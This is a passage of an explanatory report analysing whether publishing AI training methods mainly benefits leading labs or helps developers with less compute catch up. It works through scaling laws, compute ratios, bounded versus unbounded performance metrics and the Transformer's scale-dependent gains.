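# Who gains when AI methods are published: leading labs or developers with less compute

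## What does it mean for a published method to help one developer more than another?

Companies and universities that build large AI models publish some of what they learn. A published method is a technique for building or running models, such as an architecture, a training recipe or a way of preparing data, that its inventors describe publicly in enough detail for others to use. Anyone can read the description, but developers differ enormously in how much computing power, or compute, they can apply to the method, so people who study the industry disagree about who gains most when a method is published.

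On the compute-decides view, everyone gets the same idea, but the developer with the most compute benefits most from it, so the leading labs stay ahead. On the catch-up view, publication narrows the gap because it lets followers use what the leaders discovered, and discovering a method takes far more resources than reading about it.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarizes the view that compute decides who leads: if a trick helps both sides equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues that better algorithms multiply compute without replacing it, and that finding them takes compute as well. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, since it is a leading lab and its essay argues for tighter limits on chip sales to Chinese competitors. People who think publication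 helps smaller developers catch up often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that came close to the American leaders with far less compute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited open research for that success. IBTimes UK's *The Power of Open Source* quotes him as saying, "Because their work is published and open source, everyone can profit from it." "Everyone" includes OpenAI, though, and LeCun doesn't say in that remark who profits more.

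### Who is in question

The argument concerns four overlapping groups of developers. Leading labs are those whose best model is at or near the highest capability available. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the institute's index of benchmark results with 166, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI work with much less compute. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Open-weight developers let anyone download their models' trained parameters, or "weights". Academics publish a great deal but can seldom afford a large training run.

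A lab's nationality doesn't determine how open it is. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their source code and weights, but Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Meta, an American company with a very large compute budget, released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023. Having a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. A lab can therefore lag because it has too little compute, perhaps a tenth of what the leaders have or less, or because its methods are worse. Published methods directly help only with the second problem.

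### What compute buys, and how a method can stand in for it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors on that batch. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six, gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training requires. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the training compute of 809 models. By the same rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

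A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. It can also run more experiments to find out which methods work, and serve more customers once the model is finished.

A scaling law is an empirical curve that relates training compute to performance. The usual yardstick is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the relation as

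L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data, with α between 0 and 1. Because α is small, progress along the curve is expensive. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, halving L takes about 90 times as much compute. Ten times as much (still a gigantic difference in budget) removes only about 30 percent of it.

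A better method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) pictures this as a leftward shift of the whole curve when capability is plotted against compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the saving in compute the access effect and the gain in capability the performance effect.

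The compute-equivalent gain measures the size of the shift. It is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If a lab needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score with its old recipe and 10²⁴ FLOP with a new one, the gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a 10²⁴ FLOP training run with the new recipe performs like a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run with the old one.

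Together, gains of this kind can be large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less compute seven years later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates the gain from a single technique by looking for a small model with the technique that outperforms a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

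*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For a scale-invariant method, f is the same at every budget. For a scale-dependent one, f changes with the budget, so a single number can mislead. If f rises with C, a developer with more compute gains more from the same method.

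### Gaining ground and merely gaining

A developer makes an absolute gain when it improves on its own earlier level, and a relative gain when it improves its position compared with another developer. A published method can easily give every developer an absolute gain without changing the gaps between them. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence of absolute gains as evidence of relative gains.

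Distance itself has at least three measures:

- The compute ratio is how many times more compute one developer has than another, in raw or in effective terms.
- The performance gap is the difference in their scores on some test.
- The time lag is how many months the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level.

The gap between two developers can look wide or narrow depending on whether it is measured in compute, time or performance. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, for example, are two early "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as much. But R1 followed o1 within months, and the performance gap was small on some benchmarks.

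The measures can also move independently. Take a leader that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP and a laggard that trains with 10²⁴, and give both of them the method with a gain of 3. Their effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁴, so the ratio is still ten. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points on some scale, both developers climb by about 5 points and remain 10 apart. On a test with a maximum score the leader may have little room left to climb, and the same method then shrinks the performance gap. (Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of metric can settle whether the gap closes in the long run.)

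The time lag depends on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a laggard with a constant compute budget and access to all those improvements takes 12 months to reach the current level of a leader with ten times its compute. At threefold a year, it takes about 25 months. Faster shared progress shortens the lag in months without changing the compute ratio, though the leader will have advanced in the meantime.

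### Publication is one channel among several

A developer who reads about a published method doesn't have to discover it, but still has to pay for a training run. Released weights remove the need for that run too, because the model is already trained. Access to a model's outputs allows distillation, which means training one model on what another produces. This can transfer abilities even if nobody outside the original lab knows how it built them. Researchers who change employers take unpublished know-how with them. Pilz and colleagues also list leaks, industrial espionage and parallel innovation as ways that advances spread.

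All of these spread capability, and outsiders find them hard to tell apart. LeCun's examples of what DeepSeek had profited from were PyTorch, a software library, and Llama, a family of models with released weights. Neither is strictly a published method. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that many Chinese firms release open weights and a detailed technical report together, so one announcement spreads capability in two ways.

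Explanations of how Chinese labs have kept up differ. Anthropic credits their talent, their use of loopholes in American export controls, and large-scale distillation. Brookings replies that distillation can improve a model only so much, and points to real innovations in the Chinese labs' own papers. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's account, but evidence that these labs invent methods doesn't show that they caught up by reading published research. A lagging lab's success supports the catch-up view only to the extent that published methods produced it.

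### Compared with what?

Which developer gains more from publication also depends on who would have had the method, and when, if its inventors had kept it to themselves. Accounting for this can reverse the conclusion. In the example above, where one developer has ten times the other's raw compute and the method triples effective compute at either budget, publication has the following effects.

| Who uses the method before publication | Ratio of effective compute before | Ratio after both adopt it |
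|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 10 | 10 |
| Only the leader | 30 | 10 |
| Only the laggard | 3.3 | 10 |

The usual argument that compute decides who gains applies to a method that both sides pick up together, perhaps one from a university. The catch-up argument applies when a leading lab publishes a method that gave it an advantage. The reverse case deserves more attention than it gets. When a lab with little compute publishes its own invention and a leading lab adopts it, the first lab loses ground relative to the leader, even if its models are no worse than before. If both developers had already found the method privately, publication doesn't change their relative position.

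These effects are also temporary, because methods leak and other developers discover them independently. If the laggard would have worked out the leader's method within six months anyway, publication gives it a ratio of ten instead of thirty for only those six months. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives one of the few explicit estimates of such a delay. It estimates that, without the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about 6 months to arrive at either a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement about a time when few companies were trying to build such models.

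Sometimes developers can get much of the benefit of a method just from learning that it is possible. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew AlphaFold 2's design in outline, but not the specific architecture, loss functions or training innovations, which DeepMind published on the same day that the team published its own results. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. The full paper could have given that team the last ten points and saved it the time it would have needed to find them alone. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

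The time saved also varies with the reader. *Publication decisions for large language models*, from the same series as the GPT-3 estimate, estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, the volunteer collective EleutherAI would have finished its own large model about two months sooner, and Meta about two weeks sooner, because Meta had more and better-trained engineers. Both figures are guesses with wide margins, and code provides more than a description of a method does, but it makes sense that publication would save more time for a developer less able to work something out itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new methods, and that some innovations take very large amounts of computation to develop. Without publication, a lab with little compute might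 have found such a method late or never.

### What would have to be true

The compute-decides view is right about a given method only if leading labs are free to adopt it about as early as anyone else, or already have an equivalent, and its compute-equivalent gain doesn't shrink at large budgets. If the gain grows with compute, publication widens the ratio of effective compute between developers even when they all adopt the method on the same day. The result also depends on how the gap between developers is measured, since a leader near the top of a scale can gain little on it.

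The catch-up view holds only if the leader alone had the method and laggards would not soon have found it or obtained it another way. The method must also still produce its gain at a laggard's budget, and the description must be good enough to save most of the search, because a follower who has to repeat the experiments saves little. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. It also notes that even a lab that understood a rival's method instantly would need perhaps three months for a new run, and the rival would keep making progress during that time.

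Both sets of conditions could hold at once in different parts of the field. Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, while shared and private techniques matter much more for small models that reach a fixed, lower standard. A published method might therefore do little for a lab trying to build the best model but greatly help a lab that only needs to match last year's best.

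## If every developer gets the same efficiency gain, does the gap close?

When every developer adopts a method that multiplies effective compute by the same factor, the compute ratio between them stays the same. Whether the gap in performance also narrows depends largely on the shape of the curve that relates compute to performance, and on whether the gap is measured in scores or in time.

### One shift of the curve, two effects

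Pilz and colleagues treat performance, p, as a function of investment, i, which is the money that a developer spends on training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts dollars into arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts operations into performance. Together they give

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips improve f_h, while a published method improves only f_a. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as loss. A capability is something a model can do, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly once performance passes some level.

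On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, an improvement in either function moves the whole curve. The access effect is how far the curve moves left, and the performance effect is how far it moves up. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced the two terms for methods that save data, and Pilz and colleagues applied them to compute.

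Falling prices reflect the access effect. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of these savings. More importantly for the catch-up view, these figures compare a follower with the leader's past, not with what the leader can do by the time the follower gets there.

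Pilz and colleagues illustrate the point with three actors: a large compute investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic or hobbyist. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets that capability first, then the secondary actor, and finally the compute-limited actor. By then, the other two have models with far more advanced capabilities.

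Suppose, for illustration, that the three budgets are 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, that Capability X requires 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and that shared improvements multiply everyone's effective compute by ten each year. The three actors then reach Capability X after one, two and four years. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute, a thousand times what Capability X needs. All three have gained access, but their order hasn't changed, and the large investor has each new capability to itself for a year.

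A forecast of model counts shows the same contrast between a fixed standard and a moving one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP will rise from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It forecasts that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run will stay at around 14 to 16 a year. The second result partly reflects the method, which extrapolates the historical division of compute between large and small training runs. Both forecasts also count only raw compute and leave out better methods. Even so, a regulator who watched only the 10²⁵ threshold would see rapid diffusion while the number of new models near the frontier hardly changed.

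A shared efficiency gain preserves the compute ratio between developers only because it multiplies what each already has. Tucker and colleagues distinguish this from an improvement that works like giving everyone the same amount of extra data. The same distinction applies to compute. If two developers with 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP each gain the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 5.5, whereas it stays at 10 if both get a threefold multiplier.

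A training technique that saves the same share of compute at any budget multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor, so the ratio between developers stays the same. Tucker and colleagues suggest that transfer learning, in which a developer reuses what a system has learned from other data, instead adds the same fixed amount for each developer. A released model that others can build on is arguably closer to this second case, so releasing a model could narrow the ratio even where publishing its training recipe would not.

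### When budgets, access and models differ

The story of Capability X depends on three simplifying assumptions: each developer's investment stays constant, all developers have equal access to efficiency improvements, and each can use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues relax all three.

Constant investment is unrealistic. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest developers accounted for most of the growth. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over twenty times the estimate for GPT-3 three years earlier. If a leader has ten times a laggard's compute, and shared progress multiplies both developers' effective compute by ten each year, the laggard needs 12 months to match the leader's present level. If the leader also triples its budget annually while the laggard's stays the same, the ratio reaches 30 after one year and 90 after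 two, and the time needed to catch up grows to about 18 months and then about 23. Publishing more methods could shorten those times by speeding up shared progress, but it wouldn't reduce the ratio, because both developers receive the same multiplier. Pilz and colleagues add that nobody can keep up exponential growth in spending indefinitely.

Publication helps give developers the equal access to improvements that this question assumes. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such secrecy slows the spread of the leaders' advances and widens the gap. Their main result, that large investors keep their advantage when everyone shares efficiency gains, applies to a field where methods are already shared, so it doesn't show that laggards would do as well if methods were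 kept secret.

Secrecy sets a laggard back further the longer the secrets last. Suppose the methods the leader finds each year contribute a factor of three to the tenfold annual growth. If the leader publishes each method a year late, the effective ratio is 30 instead of 10, and the lag is about 18 months instead of 12. Neither figure grows after that, because the laggard receives last year's methods while the leader adds this year's. If the leader never publishes and nothing leaks, the ratio triples every year.

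Publishing training methods also doesn't give developers equal access to chips. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own, and their internal teams probably pay less for them and get them earlier than outside customers do.

The third assumption leaves out released weights, stolen models and paid access to a leading model, which some providers let customers fine-tune. When these routes are open, the gap in the models developers can use may be small even if the gap in what they can train is large.

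### The same two developers on three measures

In a hypothetical case, a leading lab trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, a laggard trains with 10²⁵, and both adopt a published method with a compute-equivalent gain of three. The leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the laggard.

Suppose one developer has ten times the effective compute of another. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for both, the smaller developer is 12 months behind. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the lag is log 10 / log 30 = 0.68 years, or about eight months.

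The single method in the example doesn't produce that improvement. Just after adopting it, the laggard can match the leader's existing model, which used 10²⁶ FLOP and the old method, in about six months instead of 12. But the leader's next model will use the new method too, and the laggard will still need 12 months to match it. To keep the lag at eight months, developers would need another shared threefold gain every year on top of their existing tenfold growth. A steady flow of published methods can therefore shorten the lag permanently, while one publication makes only the leader's older models easier to match. With a steady flow, the leader has each capability to itself for less time, but it also reaches the next one sooner.

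To estimate test scores from compute, we can assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of getting the answer right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Mertens and colleagues estimated this slope for the benchmark MMLU-Pro, assuming their compute logarithms are base 10. If the leader scores 50 percent before either developer adopts the method, the laggard, with a tenth of the compute, scores 31 percent.

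| | Before the method | After the threefold gain | When the leader reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of effective compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leader's score | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| Laggard's score | 31% | 40% | 90% |
| Gap in percentage points | 18.8 | 19.5 | 5.4 |
| Laggard's errors for each error by the leader | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The threefold gain raises both developers' scores and slightly widens the gap between them. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at 50 percent, so if the compute ratio stays fixed, the gap is widest when the two scores are equally far above and below 50 percent. On a harder test where the leader scored 10 percent, the other developer would score about 5 percent, and shared progress would widen the gap for a long time before narrowing it.

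Getting the leader from 50 to 95 percent takes about 5,300 times more effective compute, or nearly four years of growth at tenfold a year. The laggard then scores about 90 percent. The gap is only about 5 points, but anyone who has to correct the mistakes would notice that the laggard still makes about twice as many as the leader, which is a higher ratio than at the start. Someone comparing only the scores might reasonably decide that the laggard had caught up.

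### Ceilings and contests

Pilz and colleagues call an upper limit of this kind a performance ceiling. Near the ceiling, better methods improve the leader's performance very little, but the access effect is as strong as ever, so laggards keep approaching. Some ceilings are technical, because no more information can be extracted from the training data and the architecture, though the study Pilz and colleagues cite for this found it only in a simplified experiment. Others are practical. Classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. A voice-controlled device that accepts a few fixed commands doesn't become more useful when its system learns rare words. For jobs like these, the catch-up view is eventually right, even if the leader keeps its advantage in compute.

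A system can become much more useful even when its score has little room left to rise. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. On average, it completes p/(1 − p) tasks before its first error. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.9 percentage points to its success rate, but it raises the average run of successes from 99 to 999.

If the test questions stand for independent tasks, the odds in the worked example, p/(1 − p), are also the average number of successes before each error. The leader begins with an average run of 1 success and the laggard with 0.45. When they reach 95 and 90 percent, the runs are 19 and 8.6. The leader's run is 2.2 times the laggard's throughout, but the absolute difference grows from about half a task to more than ten. A customer who wants a system to work unsupervised for as long as possible would conclude from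 the same test results that the leader's advantage had grown.

Developers' earnings can also diverge. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system that raises user engagement by 5 percent is worth more to a firm with more users. They add that some products, such as self-driving cars, are hardly worth selling below a certain standard, so an efficiency gain that lifts only one or two firms above it can increase concentration. Pilz and colleagues expect that the leader may still benefit from economies of scale, or from customers who find it hard to switch, even after a performance ceiling has removed its technical advantage.

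In a contest, a developer cares about beating its rival, so it may gain nothing from an improvement that its rival also receives. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading, litigation and the competition for audiences' attention as examples. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AI players of different sizes at Hex, a two-player board game, and found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones compares this result to a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player's chance of winning is then its share of the total compute. A leader with ten times its opponent's compute wins 10 games in 11, and that doesn't change if both players triple their effective compute. Real games may not follow the lottery at ratios this high, but in a contest that does, a method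 that everyone shares doesn't improve a laggard's chance of winning.

In the extreme case, the best system takes the whole market. Tucker and colleagues observe that a shared efficiency gain then has no effect on who wins, because it doesn't change the order of the competitors. A ceiling on performance doesn't necessarily help the laggard in such a market, since a tiny advantage can be enough to win.

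### Meek and mighty metrics

It would be useful to know in advance which measures of performance will show laggards catching up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, began with loss. They compared a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. At time t, in years, the gap in loss is

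ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)ᵗ C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_a g_h g_i)ᵗ C₀]^(−α)

where C₀ is the initial compute, g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and the leader's investment, and α is 0.155. Each term is one developer's removable loss. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them does too. Diminishing returns eventually defeat even a leader whose budget grows exponentially.

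In the worked example, the compute ratio stays at ten. On the same curve, the shared threefold gain multiplies each developer's removable loss by 3^(−0.155), or 0.84, so the gap in loss narrows by 16 percent. The same method widened the gap in test scores. Both calculations are correct, and their results conflict only because they use different measures.

Fogelson and colleagues turned this observation into a general classification. They consider any measure of performance, P, that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Let the laggard's effective compute grow by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, with both factors above 1. The metric is meek if

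P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every such pair of growth rates and every starting level C₀. A metric that satisfies the basic conditions but fails this test is mighty. On a mighty metric the gap may grow forever, or it may settle at some constant size.

This test is demanding because it assumes that the leader's compute ratio grows without limit, but bounded metrics still pass it. A score that keeps rising with compute and cannot exceed some maximum must approach a limit. The leader's score approaches that limit sooner, but the laggard's approaches the same one, so the difference goes to zero. Every benchmark scored from 0 to 100 percent is therefore meek. The proof does not establish how long convergence takes.

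For a metric with no maximum, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded metric is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C goes to zero as C grows. (They require the metric's rate of change with respect to log log C to be eventually always rising or always falling, which excludes curves that keep wobbling.)

Applying one logarithm at a time shows why the double logarithm appears. The logarithm of the leader's bᵗC₀ is t log b + log C₀, and the laggard's is t log a + log C₀. The difference between these quantities grows every year, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, so a metric that grows exactly like log log C has a permanent gap of fixed size. The gap closes if the metric grows more slowly than that and keeps widening if it grows faster.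 Because log log C grows very slowly, almost any unbounded measure of practical interest is likely to be mighty.

The condition is less strict if the leader's compute doesn't grow faster than the laggard's. When both grow at the same rate, their ratio stays fixed, and by the same kind of reasoning the dividing line is log C. The gap on a metric proportional to log C then stays constant, because a tenfold compute advantage adds the same number of points at any level. Fogelson and colleagues cite work in which a general capability index, built from many benchmarks, rises roughly linearly with log compute. On such an index, shared methods alone would never let the laggard catch up, and the gap would grow if the leader also kept increasing its relative budget.

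Many metrics that have a maximum score have a counterpart that may have none, even though both describe the same ability. In games, a player's win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100 percent, but its underlying strength may have no maximum. Any cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, yet chess engines may continue to improve for many more orders of magnitude of compute. Whether machines with little compute have caught up in chess therefore depends on whether the goal is to beat people or to beat the best engine.

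Task length is a more consequential example. Suppose a job consists of n independent steps, and the AI system gets each step wrong with probability ε. The longest job that it can finish with probability q has

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

steps. With a 1 percent error rate, a system can complete about 69 steps with a 50 percent chance of success. With an error rate of half a percent, it can complete about 138. The gap in error rates between two such systems is half a percentage point and can only dwindle as both improve. The gap in the length of job that they can handle grows, because a system with half the error rate can always manage a job about twice as long.

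Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers whose needs correspond to these two measures. The first has to check an AI agent's code at regular intervals, perhaps every few hours' worth of human work, and wants it to be right as often as possible within each interval. Her success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so she will have less and less reason to prefer the model that cost more to train. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can complete with an acceptable chance of failure, and he will keep benefiting from larger models. Both work in the same field and may use the same agents, so whether laggards have caught up in software engineering depends on which engineer's needs are considered.

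The choice between a meek metric and a mighty one depends on what someone wants to use the models for, and most benchmarks weren't designed with that question in mind. Fogelson and colleagues ask analysts to treat this choice as a substantive decision, which seems right. Converging benchmark scores are weak evidence for the catch-up view if scores on any test with a maximum would eventually converge.

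### How long the long run is

The results for meek and mighty metrics are limits as time goes to infinity. If two developers start level, the gap between them must open before it can close, and it may be widest during the years that matter most. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years, then falls to roughly 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It shrinks this much even though the leader outspends the meek developer by more than 300,000 to one by the tenth year. By the twentieth, the leader's training run would cost over $100 trillion. No developer could spend that much, but the gap would be smaller if the leader spent less.

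The timing depends on the scaling law and on what users need. Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years if they use an older estimate of the scaling exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155. The leader's advantage lasts longer when they assume that a task requires several correct benchmark answers in a row.

Gundlach and colleagues also limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Such text offers a limited number of abilities to learn, each rarer than the last. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, can teach skills beyond imitation, and they are unsure whether their argument holds there. They also note that very small differences in average loss can hide large differences in ability, since mastering the rules of arithmetic may help a model predict only a small fraction of the text. These are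 serious reservations for a theory about current systems, many of which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of metric with a simulation that begins with GPT-4's release in March 2023. It uses the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path more slowly. The simulation is simplified, and the same pattern would occur over fewer years if the horizon doubled faster.

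With these constants, the gap between the two developers' success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and is less than 3 points after ten years. By then the leader's time horizon is about 14,000 hours and the other developer's is 67 hours, so either model could be used for one-hour tasks, but only the leader's could be used for a year-long project.

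The time lag behaves differently from both. Under the same growth rates, the developer with a fixed budget advances along the leader's path at 55 percent of the leader's speed. After ten years it reaches the level the leader had after five and a half, and it needs another eight years to reach the leader's present level. Its lag in months grows without limit, even while its score on any bounded test converges with the leader's.

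Most of that 55 percent comes from shared methods. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may keep some innovations to themselves, which would make it harder for others to catch up, but they point out that bounded metrics still converge as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. They treat methods that favour large budgets as extra growth for the leader, which doesn't change the classification either. This is true in the limit, but the delay could be very long. If the fixed-budget developer received no algorithmic improvements and relied on cheaper hardware alone, it would move at 13 percent of the leader's speed instead of 55. In the simulation, it would reach a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks about 15 years after GPT-4's release, compared with three and a half years if it had access to every improvement.

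The difference of more than 11 years is an upper bound on how much publication could help such a developer, because it assumes that secrecy would be perfect, that the developer would discover nothing on its own, and that the leaders would progress just as fast without reading one another's work.

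## Do the most important methods work better with more compute?

This report has so far assumed that a shared method multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor. With scale-dependent methods, the gain changes with the size of the training run. Suppose a laggard trains with 10²⁵ FLOP and a leader with 10²⁶, and both adopt a new method that multiplies effective compute by 10 at the smaller scale and by 20 at the larger. The laggard's next model performs as though it had used 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method, and the leader's as though it had used 2 × 10²⁷. The leader's advantage in effective compute doubles from 10x to 20x.

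The gap grows more between developers who start further apart in compute. If the gain from a method keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer with 100 times as much compute as another ends up with 400 times as much effective compute.

These ratios express compute as the amount the old method would need for the same performance. Once both developers use the new method, the laggard still needs only ten times its present compute to match the leader, but that tenfold difference now produces a larger gap in performance. On an index where the old method gave 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the new method adds 10 points to the laggard's score and 13 to the leader's, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13. On Epoch AI's graph of capability against compute, the line gets steeper as well as moving left. This scale dependence widens the performance gap but doesn't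 by itself lengthen the laggard's wait in months, because the laggard has no more compute to make up than before.

### What the Transformer was worth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues examined whether the gains from the methods behind modern language models depend on scale. They were trying to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablations on a small model of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

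Most components gave small gains. A newer activation function (a simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave a 1.17x gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. The choice of learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, and moving it from after each layer's main calculation to before it gave the largest of these gains, 1.87x.

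The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the gain from changing the basic architecture, makes a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

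The change of architecture was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer, which Google researchers described publicly in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. To see how the comparison changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted the usual scaling law

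L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, with L here as the total loss and 1.9 as the part that training can't remove. The exponent α, which gives the slope, was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with components in the style of 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The later refinements hardly changed the slope, but the Transformer itself did.

The Transformer's measured advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives about 77x.

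The LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 (the ratio of the two exponents), or about 1.39. If both developers use Transformers, a leader with ten times a laggard's compute would therefore have an advantage equivalent to 24 times the compute with LSTMs, close to the invented example above.

The Transformer is the clearest known example of a method that favours large budgets, but on other measures its effect is less dramatic. If we extend the curves to budgets of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, the laggard's removable loss is 17 percent higher than the leader's when both use LSTMs and 24 percent higher when both use Transformers. Yet the absolute difference in loss shrinks slightly, from about 0.22 to 0.19, because both losses are much lower with Transformers.

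### A correction that mattered only to large developers

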